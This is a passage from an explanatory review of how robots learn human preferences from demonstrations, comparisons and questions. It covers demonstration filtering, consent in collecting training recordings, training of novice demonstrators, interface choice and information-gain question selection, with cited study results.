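A program introduced the damage and the simulator was simple, so these effects may be larger or smaller with real operators. The audit also didn't include PICKER, which compares situations as well as actions.

### How a filter can remove a preference

All these studies measure whether the robot completes the task, but not whether it learned anyone's preferences. A filter that raises the success rate can discard a minority's preferences along with the mistakes.

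Suppose 30 people each record one demonstration of carrying a cup of coffee across a table. Twenty-seven take the direct route, and three make a wide detour to keep the coffee away from a laptop. A filter that works like the most successful one in Bedi's audit compares each demonstration with its five nearest neighbours and discards the six that differ most from their neighbours. Each detour has only two others like it, so the filter probably discards all three. The robot still delivers the cup, perhaps more reliably than before, but it no longer has any evidence that someone cares about the laptop. Demonstrations from a larger group of careful people would have been less likely to be discarded, because they would have been one another's nearest neighbours.

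PICKER's selections depend heavily on who records the target demonstrations. If the policy would go straight ahead and the targets pass the laptop on the left, a candidate that passes on the right has an error in the opposite direction, so its agreement is negative and PICKER tends to reject it. This is useful when the targets show the correct way to do a task. For example, when the task was to put a book in the back compartment of a desk caddy, PICKER mostly avoided demonstrations that used the front one. But when either way would do, PICKER still judges everyone's demonstrations by the choice of the few people who recorded the targets.

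Filtering can also exclude whole groups of people. In the robomimic test, PICKER selected about 34 of its 45 demonstrations from the two most experienced operators and only four or five from the two beginners. If older or disabled people tend to have less steady hands, a filter that favours steady hands will underrepresent whatever they want done differently. It is safer to discard recordings for specific faults, such as a dropped cup, and to compare each person's recordings with one another before comparing them with anyone else's. The designer should also check how many recordings from each person remain. Training beginners may reduce how many of their recordings need to be discarded.

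### Who demonstrates now

Mandlekar and colleagues needed six operators, but companies now collect recordings from far larger groups. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film their work with small cameras on the head, chest or wrist. The company says its network recorded more than a million hours in the platform's first month of testing. The robotics company Figure also pays people to film everyday tasks. Memories.ai's chief executive says customers want more variety in places, tasks and camera angles, and that recordings of two people making coffee in different kitchens are useful. Gandhi and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for small datasets, where one consistent style works best.

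Buyers also care whose habits the demonstrations show. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a three-bedroom house that the company Objectways built on an office floor in Karur, southern India, so that staff can film themselves doing chores. Most clients are in the United States, so the company also pays Americans to record housework, since a robot that learned to grip the steel plates common in India might crush a ceramic one.

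At a textile factory in the same city, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month and was packing aprons while wearing a GoPro camera. It was the third time she had been told to wear one. She learned from NPR's reporters, not from the company, that the recordings would train robots to do her job. Other workers sign up knowing they will be paid by the hour for the data. Astha Kapoor, who co-founded an institute that studies technology's effects on people, calls the practice exploitation.

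Office workers have had similar experiences. In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and taking occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Meta told staff in an internal memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Employees couldn't opt out, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta suspended the programme in June after an engineer found that people across the company could read the data, including private conversations, and it was still suspended in September. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme returned, but hasn't said whether it used the data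 to train any models.

Even when a company discloses what it records, people may dispute whether they agreed freely. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier, a platform where freelancers help train AI systems. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the platform's owner, Scale AI, rejects the allegations and says contributors agree to its practices. Regulators haven't found any wrongdoing.

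### What consent and purpose mean for the data

Consent matters first to the worker, who may be helping to automate her own job. It also affects what a learner can infer. Kirubakaran didn't know she was teaching, so she had no reason to slow down at a difficult fold or repeat a step that a camera might miss. Her recordings need a literal learner, because a pragmatic one would treat the way she happened to pack each apron as a deliberate signal.

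People who know they are training an AI system may change their behaviour, as the players in Treiman and colleagues' bargaining experiments did. This is an argument for secrecy, but a company can explain what the recordings are for and still ask people to work as usual. Someone who knows the purpose can also point out what the camera can't show, for example that she skipped a check because she was behind on her quota.

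The purpose of the work also determines whose preferences a recording reflects. Kirubakaran packs aprons for a wage, presumably at the pace and in the way her employer requires. A reward function that explains her movements may describe what her employer wants, or what she has to do to keep her job. It is weak evidence of how she would like things done, and even weaker evidence of what someone who later buys a robot to fold laundry at home would want.

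Letting people withdraw also changes the data. Before Meta suspended its programme, it let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. That protects passwords and immigration documents, but it leaves an agent trained on the recordings with little evidence of how carefully people handle private information. The designer could fill that gap with made-up documents and volunteers who know what they are demonstrating. Each recording should carry a note of who set the task, what the demonstrator knew about the recording's use, and whether the demonstrator could refuse or pause, so that the learner doesn't have to infer these conditions.

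## Training demonstrators and choosing the interface

Training could turn some beginners whom a filter would exclude into useful demonstrators, and a better interface could prevent some of their clumsy movements. Almost all studies of training and interfaces measure how well a robot performs a task, not whether it learned a preference.

### Judging demonstrations by the robot they train

People can complete a task easily and still record demonstrations that teach a robot little, partly because they rely on touch and small corrections that the robot can't reproduce. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Endong Sun, Yuqing Zhu and Matthew Howard of King's College London propose judging a set of demonstrations by how often a robot trained on them succeeds, rather than by whether the person completed the task. This is a version of the machine teaching problem that uses the robot's success rate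 instead of the distance from a known correct model, because nobody can write down the correct settings of a large neural network.

The researchers first used the test in simulation to find out which style of demonstration people should learn. A program generated demonstrations of gripping an object and of inserting a peg. In the consistent style, the path, the angle of the gripper at contact and the timing stayed much the same across demonstrations. Each of the other styles varied one of these and held the rest fixed. Every demonstration completed the task. For each style and task, they trained four policies on 30 demonstrations each and ran each policy 10 times.

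| Style of demonstration | Robot's success at gripping | Robot's success at inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path varies | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Contact angle varies | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing varies | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Varying one element lowered success by 70 percentage points on average. The researchers chose 30 demonstrations because that was the smallest number that reliably worked with this type of policy, so the table shows the effect of variation when data are scarce. A policy trained on hundreds of demonstrations might be affected much less.

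### Training novices with augmented reality

The researchers then tried to teach the consistent style to 20 people who knew nothing about robotics. They randomly divided them into two groups of ten. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer graphics to the wearer's view. They moved real objects by hand while keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper, and software converted their movements into robot movements.

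1. Everyone gave 30 demonstrations of picking up a prism and 30 of picking up a cube, without guidance.
2. Everyone practised with the prism 90 more times. The training group saw a tube around the target path, markings on the faces to grip, and a speed bar. These cues turned red when the hand left the tube, tilted more than 15° from vertical or moved at more than twice a reference speed. The control group practised without cues.
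3. The researchers removed the cues. Everyone gave 30 new demonstrations of each earlier task and 30 of a longer one, placing two objects in a bowl in a set order.

The researchers replayed all the demonstrations on a real robot to confirm that they worked. Then, for each person and task, they trained a new policy and ran it 10 times on the robot.

| Task | Training group, before | Training group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
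|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 14% | 75% | 17% | 15% |
| Cube | 22% | 91% | 22% | 25% |
| Two objects in order | – | 55% | – | 0% |

After training, the training group's robots led by an average of 63 percentage points on the two single-block tasks and by 55 on the longer one. The control group did the same amount of practice and hardly improved, so repetition alone can't explain the difference. People in the training group also made more similar movements after training. When they closed the gripper on the prism, its angle differed between demonstrations by an average of 19° before training and 4° afterwards.

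All 20 people returned about two months later and recorded new tasks without cues or a refresher. In one, they had to reach an object by passing an obstacle on the left or the right. Robots taught by the training group succeeded on 48.5% of trials, compared with 24.5% for the control group. With five kinds of fruit, the averages were 84.6% and 45.6%. Each robot learned every task from scratch, so the training group's advantage came from what its members had retained.

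Another ten novices did the same practice with Chen, Wang and colleagues' *ARCap* (2024), which warns people while they record. In this study it warned them about their view, speed, collisions and movements the robot couldn't make. The warnings stayed on during the final recordings, but the robots trained on those recordings succeeded on only 20% of trials with the prism, 27% with the cube and none with the two objects. The two systems also taught different things, so this doesn't prove that training beforehand is better than live feedback. ARCap's warnings help people make movements a robot can execute, while the training cues steered people towards one style that had already worked in simulation.

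The results come from small groups, one robot, one learning method and objects that stayed still on a table. Experts chose which styles to compare and set up the cues by hand, and someone would have to repeat this work for a very different task.

### Whether the benefit of live feedback lasts

In *ARMADA*, Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024) separately tested how much people retain. They asked 15 people to pull a tissue from a box, put away a soft toy and wipe a table with their bare hands. Participants first worked without seeing a robot, then with a virtual robot that followed their hands, and finally without it again. A real robot replayed the recordings successfully 1.3% of the time in the first round, 71.1% in the second and 33.3% in the third, so people kept a little under half of the gain.

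Some of what participants kept may have come from the instructions. The researchers asked for natural human movement in the first round, but in the last round they asked people to move so that the unseen robot would complete the task. Participants also gave only 15 demonstrations with the virtual robot, compared with 90 practice rounds in the King's College London study. The studies also measure different things, since a recording that replays successfully may still be a poor example to learn from.

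### Training people to give rewards

Research on training people to teach robots began with simpler skills. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) found that feedback raised people's teaching efficiency by about 169–180% compared with unguided teaching. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), guidance reduced the error in what a simple robot learned by up to 66.5%. In *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024), novices drew an arrow for the force a robot arm should apply, then saw the ideal arrow beside it. This training improved the accuracy of what the robot learned by 79% on average, and by 64% for a skill people had not practised.

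Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, asked people to score a robot's movements instead of demonstrating them. Twenty novices, again in two groups of ten, watched a small arm on a screen and used a slider to give each movement a reward. They scored eight movements per skill. In the first skill, the robot had to reach a point, and the correct score was

reward = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + length of the movement²)

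with both lengths in millimetres and the distance measured before the arm moves. A 40 mm movement from 30 mm away scores −25, whichever direction it takes. As the researchers acknowledge, this is counterintuitive. The robot's algorithm works out for itself how useful the next position is, so a person who gives extra points for heading towards the target is answering a different question from the one the algorithm asks.

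In the training, people first scored movements of equal length from equal distances, then movements that differed only in direction, then only in distance, then only in length, and finally a random mixture. The training group saw the ideal score on a second slider. Afterwards, the error in their scores fell by 83% and the error in the robot's path by 89%, while the control group showed no significant change.

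The second skill was reaching a line, and nobody had received guidance on it. The error in the training group's scores fell by 64%. The robot's path error fell by 70%, but this drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the reward is ambiguous, with several policies earning the same total on this task. The results are good evidence that people learned to score a new skill more accurately, but not that the robot consistently performed it better.

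Ten more people were trained to demonstrate actions directly. When the task was to reach the point, robots taught this way followed the ideal path more closely over the first 2.8 seconds, but robots taught with rewards did better over longer periods. When the task was to reach the line, robots taught with rewards were already doing better after about 0.7 seconds.

### Learning from the robot's requests

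A robot can also train its teacher through the demonstrations it requests. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first requests demonstrations starting close to the goal, then gradually moves the starting point further away. The paper compares this method with EARLY, an algorithm that requests demonstrations where its estimates seem least reliable.

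The 26 participants used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube past an obstacle. They gave ten demonstrations from starting points they chose, ten from points the robot chose, and then ten more from points they chose. Afterward, they taught a new task with a second obstacle and no guidance.

| Median result | Gradual requests | EARLY |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts while the robot chose | 5 | 11 |
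| Robot's success after guidance | 90% | 0% |
| Change in success from before guidance | +15 points | 0 |
| Robot's success on the new task | 45% | 0% |

Gradual requests also took people about 40% as much time, though participants didn't find the work significantly less demanding. Eight of the 13 people who received gradual requests noticed that they became harder, and seven said they had copied the strategy. Only one person in the other group recognised that the robot was asking about areas where it lacked confidence.

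Much of the difference between 90% and 0% may come from the algorithms rather than the teaching, because each group's robots learned with a different one. In simulations with an expert's demonstrations, the gradual method solved the first pushing task every time, while EARLY succeeded about 40% of the time. Comparing performance before and after guidance is fairer, but that improvement is much smaller, and without an unguided group we can't tell how much of it came from practice. People's reports of their strategies are better evidence that they learn more from requests whose pattern they can understand.

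### Hand guiding, joysticks and gestures

The interface affects how well even an experienced teacher can demonstrate. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) collected 168 demonstrations from eight people who guided a robot arm by hand, steered it with a joystick or controlled it with hand gestures. They measured how often the robot successfully replayed the recordings and how long the demonstrations took on average.

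| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a peg | 88.0%, 17 s | 99.2%, 26 s | 92.7%, 38 s |
| Touching a point with a probe | 83.0%, 20 s | 80.3%, 39 s | 72.2%, 42 s |
| Wrapping a cable | 58.1%, 24 s | 53.1%, 65 s | 48.8%, 75 s |

Hand guiding was always the quickest, and everyone found it the easiest. The joystick did best on the peg task, which mostly required straight movements from above, but people struggled with it when they had to turn the gripper precisely. Five of the eight participants would choose hand guiding for similar tasks, and two preferred gestures. With so few participants, the small differences in success may be due to chance.

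Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) went further in *How to Train Your Robots?* by training policies on the recordings. One person demonstrated each of three tasks 100 times with each interface: hand guiding, a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse (a kind of 3D joystick). Hand guiding produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did badly at pressing the pump on a bottle of hand sanitiser, because the system recorded where the hand went but not how hard it pushed. Force sensors don't fully solve this. According to *A System for Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Bimanual Manipulation Policies* (2022), a person guiding the arm adds forces of their own, which makes the readings unusable for learning. A robot may therefore fail to learn from hand guiding that someone wants it to wipe a table gently.

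Hand guiding also takes physical effort. Most of the 12 students in Li and colleagues' user study preferred it for controlling the robot, but most would choose a remote interface for collecting a large dataset. Hand guiding produced more consistent actions on the drawer and the glass, while remote control covered a wider range of positions, so a mixture may give the benefits of both. Policies trained on hand-guided and virtual-reality demonstrations together did 20% better on average than policies trained on a single interface. For the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations led to 75% success, compared with 70% for 100 hand-guided ones. Good data for this kind of learner therefore seem to combine consistent actions with varied situations.

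The interface also affects how people move, and a learner could mistake those effects for preferences. Li and colleagues point out that joystick-style controllers make it easy to move in straight lines. If someone steers a cup around a laptop in two straight stretches with a sharp corner between them, the joystick probably caused that shape. The designer can check by asking the same person to demonstrate the task with another interface, since a real preference should appear in both recordings.

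### Teaching a long task in steps

Long demonstrations are tiring, and a mistake near the end can spoil the whole recording. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets people divide a task into steps as they demonstrate it. If a step goes wrong, the robot repeats the earlier steps by itself and the person resumes the demonstration at the failed step.

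Sixteen people taught a robot to restock a supermarket shelf, both in steps and in one go. The robot had to lift a carton out of a box from above, put it down, grip it again from the side and place it on the shelf. Ten people did better in steps, five did better in one go and one did equally well with both. Overall success rates were 65.5% in steps and 51.1% in one go, but the difference in performance scores was far from statistically significant (p = 0.98). Errors occurred in 55% of the stepwise trials and 76% of the others.

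Eight people preferred teaching in steps, six preferred teaching in one go, and two liked both equally. One participant valued being able to "save my work" after each successful step. People felt less time pressure when teaching in steps but found that it took more physical effort. Since neither method suits everyone, a protocol could let people choose between them after a practice round.

People pushed the arm to the limits of its joints more often when they taught in steps, and Ajanović and colleagues suspect that they paid less attention to how the arm got from one step to the next. People who care about the path between steps, such as keeping the carton away from other goods, may therefore show that preference less clearly when they divide the task.

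### When consistency hides a preference

Participants at King's College London learned to make movements that a robot could copy. The researchers chose the target path, so following it revealed nothing about what the participants wanted. In the obstacle task, the robots used both the left and the right route, but the researchers had asked for 30 demonstrations of each. The test therefore doesn't show whether trained people would keep varying their routes without being asked.

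Training could even remove the evidence a learner needs. A learner with β = 1 could infer a penalty of about 3.4 minutes for crossing the garden because the walker crossed it on two walks out of ten. If training taught the walker to take the same route every time, they would presumably always go round. Thirty such walks would be about 700 times as likely with a penalty of 8 minutes as with one of 3.4, so the learner would greatly overestimate how much the walker minds crossing.

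The habit may also spread to tasks that the training never covered. People practised staying inside the tube only with the prism, but their paths with the cube varied about 94% less, which made their robots more successful. But in a kitchen, the same habit could keep people from making the wide detour they would otherwise make around a laptop.

Training can address how people express a preference without specifying what they should want. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgements.) Participants learned the scoring rules of a driving game and then compared pairs of short routes. One way to compare routes is by the points each collects, and another is by how far each route's decisions fall short of the best ones, which is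 called regret. A detour to pick up a coin can look good on points but bad on regret.

With ten people per group, training people in either measure made their choices fit that measure significantly better. When participants moved to a different game, training in counting points still affected their choices, but training in regret did not, possibly because the calculations had tired them. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" also shifted choices slightly in the same direction as training in counting points.

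Answers that fit the learner's assumption more closely didn't always help it. In the original game, training people to count points improved the fit, but the reward functions the learner inferred from their answers led to worse behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity left when a learner sees only which route collects more points. They could detect the problem because they had assigned the scoring rules and so knew the right answer.

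A protocol for learning preferences could use the same arrangement. People would first practise on tasks with assigned goals, where the designer can check whether the learner recovers those goals, and then demonstrate their own preferences without cues. The cues during practice could cover grip and speed limits but leave the choice of route to the person. The designer should also keep a few recordings from before the training. If someone kept well away from the laptop then but no longer does, the designer should ask which recording shows what they want.

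## Combining demonstrations with questions and comparisons

When two recordings suggest different preferences, the simplest remedy is for the AI system to show the person both and ask. It often needs to, because many tasks are hard to perform but easy to judge. Someone who struggles to steer a robot arm with a keyboard can still see which of two movements is better. People may also want a system to act differently from how they act themselves. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites research which found that people want self-driving cars to drive less aggressively than they do. If so, even a perfect recording of their driving would teach the system the wrong preference.

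Demonstrations can also leave out something the person cares about. For example, someone demonstrating how to carry a mug might steer it away from a laptop but forget about the people nearby.

### One formula for several kinds of feedback

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat each kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people choose according to the Boltzmann model:

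P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

A reward function scores only the robot's movements, so the learner also has to match each option with a movement.

| Feedback | Options | Movement the learner scores |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The one they showed |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on display | The one they picked |
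| Correction | Every push the person could have given the arm | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, then standing still |

What the learner can infer depends on the options the person could have chosen. Comparing two trajectories that both deliver the cup gives no evidence about how much the person wants it delivered, but a demonstration does, because the person could have stopped halfway. To combine several pieces of feedback, the learner multiplies their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of feedback.

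The learner knows which options the person had in a comparison, but in a demonstration it has to assume them and can be wrong. Suppose someone with a stiff shoulder can only carry a cup low, although they would like the robot to carry it high. The learner initially considers both preferences equally likely, and the preferred height is worth 2 more than the other. With β = 1, a learner that assumes the person could have used either height becomes 88% sure after one demonstration that they prefer low. If it knew they could only carry the cup low, it would stay at 50%.

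The person then watches the robot carry a cup both ways and picks the high one. The learner with the right options now assigns 88% probability to the right answer, but the other is only back to 50%, where it started. After three demonstrations, it would need three comparisons to get back to 50%.

### Choosing the most informative question

A comparison between two trajectories provides at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. Demonstrations usually provide more, but they are often imprecise. Palan and colleagues therefore use demonstrations to estimate the rewards roughly, then use comparisons to refine the estimate. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) improved how the method chooses its questions.

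1. The person gives one or more demonstrations, and Bayesian IRL uses them to assign a probability to each possible set of weights.
2. The software looks for the pair of trajectories that would make the most informative comparison.
3. The person picks one, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities.
4. The software returns to the second step, and stops when no remaining question is worth asking.

The measure in the second step is information gain:

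information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 0 when one answer is certain and 1 when both are equally likely. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward function, averaged over the reward functions it considers possible. This second term is high when the person would find the choice hard.

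Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the person cares only about keeping the cup low or only about keeping it away from the laptop. It could ask them to compare a low path beside the laptop with a high path well clear of it. It could also ask them to compare two mirror-image paths, one passing to the left of the laptop and the other to the right, at the same height and distance.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the reward were known | Information gain |
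|---|---|---|---|
| Low or clear, always answered correctly | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Low or clear, answered correctly 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Left or right | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The left-or-right question is useless because the person would answer at random whatever they cared about. Yet the robot can't predict the answer to any of the three questions, so a measure based only on unpredictability rates them equally. Palan and colleagues' original measure, volume removal, has this flaw. Bıyık and colleagues show that it can give its highest score to a comparison between two identical trajectories.

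Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come first. A demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, but the software can choose better questions after seeing it. Their proof holds for a single question but is weaker for a series, because the software always picks the best next question without planning ahead, which they acknowledge carries no guarantee for the series as a whole. In their simulations, starting with a demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Jeon, Milli and Dragan found the same order when their software could choose the kind of feedback, with demonstrations most informative early on and comparisons later.

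The software subtracts a penalty from each question's information gain and ends the session when the result is negative for every question. The designer has to set that penalty by deciding how many bits of information justify taking a minute of someone's time.

### Trials with simulated and real people

In simulations where Palan and colleagues knew the true reward, one demonstration and 10 comparisons gave as accurate an estimate of it as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. Three demonstrations helped more than one in a landing task and, early on, in a driving task, but were worse than one with a robot arm. The researchers think this is because good demonstrations are harder to produce with an arm, so extra ones increased the robot's confidence in the wrong reward weights.

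Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. In simulation, the two methods had worked about equally well. Participants thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both). Many had struggled with the keyboard controls. Several of the robots trained only on demonstrations put so much weight on avoiding the block that they didn't reach for the goal when the block was closer to them than in training.

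However, participants didn't find the combined system significantly easier. Some complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. The researchers had assigned the goals, so the study doesn't show that the robot learned anyone's own preferences.

Bıyık and colleagues came closer to testing that. Fifteen people taught a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and 12 taught the real arm. The participants first ranked the features, then answered 30 questions, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. They found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also watched the behaviour each method had learned and said the information-gain version matched their preferences better.

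### Asking for help where the learner fails

A learner can also ask for another demonstration. In DAgger, the expert supplies the right action in every situation the learner gets into, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Its successors call the expert only when some signal suggests trouble. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) describes several such signals, including disagreement between the learner's action and the expert's, and disagreement among several copies of the policy. ThriftyDAgger looks for situations that are both unfamiliar and risky, while Diff-DAgger uses the error measure on which a diffusion policy was trained.

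All these methods decide when to call the expert, but they leave the content of the demonstration to chance. The expert takes over in whatever attempt triggered the call, from wherever the robot has ended up. With a small budget, the robot may spend most of its requests on one common mistake. DISEIL chooses what to request:

1. The robot practises, and the software finds the moment when each failed attempt began to go wrong.
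2. It groups the failures by features such as the object's position and angle and its distance from the robot's hand.
3. From the largest groups, it picks one with serious errors, giving lower priority to kinds of failure it has recently corrected.
4. Language models describe the problem and propose a starting arrangement for the next demonstration.
5. The software checks that the arrangement is physically possible and that the robot still fails there. The expert then demonstrates from it.

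Khanal and colleagues compared DISEIL with DAgger's successors on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of sensor input. In each setting, every method had the same policy, expert and initial demonstrations, and could request 20 more demonstrations. DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, though it tied for first in one. Its lead over the best competitor averaged 2.8 percentage points and never exceeded 5.6. In several settings, the lead was no larger than the variation between training runs.

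The choice mattered more when there were fewer demonstrations. In the three settings where Khanal and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the lead was 9.1 points with 10 and 2.9 points with 20. Grouping the failures seems to be the most important component. Success fell by 4.4 points when the software instead corrected whichever failure had the largest error, while removing any other component lowered it by 0.7 to 2.4 points.

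A person was the expert only in the simplest task, a small grid. Programs gave the demonstrations in the other tasks, so the study provides little evidence about tired or inconsistent teachers. It also counted demonstrations rather than the time they took, and DISEIL's demonstrations may be longer because they start earlier in the attempt. The software also needs exact positions, which a simulator supplies but a real robot would have to estimate.

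A more basic limitation for learning preferences is that DISEIL requests help only when the robot fails at the task. A robot that delivers every cup but passes very close to the laptop never fails, so it never asks about the laptop.

### Detecting what a demonstration left unclear

*Robots That Know What to Ask* presents a method for finding such gaps. It starts from a version of the Boltzmann model with a separate β for each feature:

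P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁ × feature₁ + β₂w₂ × feature₂ + …)

Here β₁ measures how carefully the person attended to the first feature, and w₁ measures how much they care about it. The two numbers appear only as a product, so if that product is close to zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have attended to it. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

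The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If someone always carries the cup 9 to 11 cm above the table but 12 to 48 cm from the laptop, they were probably controlling the height and not the distance. To judge how much variation is normal, the software compares the observed variation with that in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator either controls the feature or ignores it.

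The robot then names the feature, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the new demonstrations with the old ones, it assumes a high β for the laptop feature in the new ones and a low β in the old ones. It assumes the reverse for the other features. If someone lifts the mug high to make its distance from the laptop obvious, the robot is then less likely to conclude that they don't care about height.

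In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations and up to five more, this worked better than asking about random features. In the user study, 12 participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers scored the learned rewards by the quality of the movements they would select, with the difference between the worst and best movements set to 1.

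| What the robot did before asking | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the unclear feature | +0.021 |

The differences between naming the feature and the other two conditions were statistically significant, but much of the gain came from the weighting. Without the weighting, the demonstrations that followed an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The weighting is easier to justify after an explanation, which gives reason to think that people were attending to the named feature. Most participants said that they were, and the features the robot hadn't named varied more. After watching the robot's behaviour instead, people often misidentified the problem.

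The explanation didn't reduce the workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour, and two preferred neither. The researchers told the robot which feature to name, so the study didn't test whether the robot can detect unclear features in real people's demonstrations.

The detection rule has weak points. A person with a stiff shoulder might carry the cup low every time, and the robot would conclude that height was well demonstrated. People trained to repeat one path would make every feature look well demonstrated. The software also has a language model remove features that "a typical human" wouldn't consider necessary for the task, to avoid asking about trivia, so someone with an unusual preference may never get the question that would reveal it.

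### Asking for comparisons instead of new demonstrations

Asking for another demonstration returns the work to a person who has already had trouble showing what they want. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker and colleagues, uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons. The usual method of collecting demonstrations and then asking for comparisons starts from everything the demonstrations seem to imply, including wrong conclusions about neglected features, and uses early questions to correct them. Merker and colleagues first edit the robot's starting belief, keeping what it learned about well-demonstrated features, erasing what it concluded about unclear ones, and setting the weights of apparently irrelevant ones close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the unclear features, so choosing questions by information gain leads to questions about those features without further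 instruction.

In simulations of a robot carrying a coffee cup or a kitchen utensil, the edited belief improved performance over the usual method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions.

Merker and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell people what to focus on. Twelve participants each used the system with the edited belief, with an explanation naming the unclear feature, with both, and with neither. Each participant answered 80 questions, 10 on each of two tasks for each version. The edited belief and the explanation each led to significantly better rewards, and using both helped most. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the perceived workload. As in the study with demonstrations, the researchers had assigned the objectives and told the system which features were unclear.

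People who answered comparisons reported far less physical demand than those who had guided the arm in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire). The difference in overall workload (17.4 versus 24.2) was not statistically significant. Comparisons therefore seem to save physical effort, but there is no good evidence yet that they save mental effort.

### Open questions from a language model

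Comparisons and demonstrations can reveal only preferences that the robot's features can express. In conversation, people can describe preferences that those features leave out. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model, GPT-4, interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements. They call this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. Each interview covered one of three subjects: which online articles the person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

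The model asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline cases for others to judge. The remaining participants described their preferences in a paragraph or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability the model had given to each person's actual answers.

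The interviews led to better predictions than written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm this for the moral subject. For the articles, open questions were significantly better than labelling examples. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

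Written descriptions can fail because people don't foresee the cases that matter. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A demonstrator who forgets about the laptop makes the same kind of omission, which a good question can reveal. However, Li and colleagues measured what people say about described cases, and people may not know how close a cup can come to a laptop until they see it.

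GPT-4 had no explicit measure of which question would be most informative, and Li and colleagues suggested adding one. Later work includes *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) and MAPLE, a 2025 system that Merker and colleagues cite. In MAPLE, a language model helps select the comparisons.

### What questions cost

Every question takes time and attention, and tired people give worse answers. Bıyık and colleagues let simulated users answer "about equal" when they couldn't tell two options apart. This reduced wrong answers and sped up learning, especially with volume removal, which generates more of these hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues also mention research suggesting that information-gain questions, even when easy to answer, can make people think the robot hasn't learned things it has, because it keeps asking about whatever is still uncertain. People who think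 this might start repeating or exaggerating preferences the robot already knows.

How a system asks a question can also change the answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shifted people's choices slightly by rewording a question about two paths. Li and colleagues checked for a related effect by comparing people who had talked to the language model with people who had only written a description. Both groups judged the test cases in much the same way. This suggests that there was no large shift, but a comparison between groups of this size could miss a small one.

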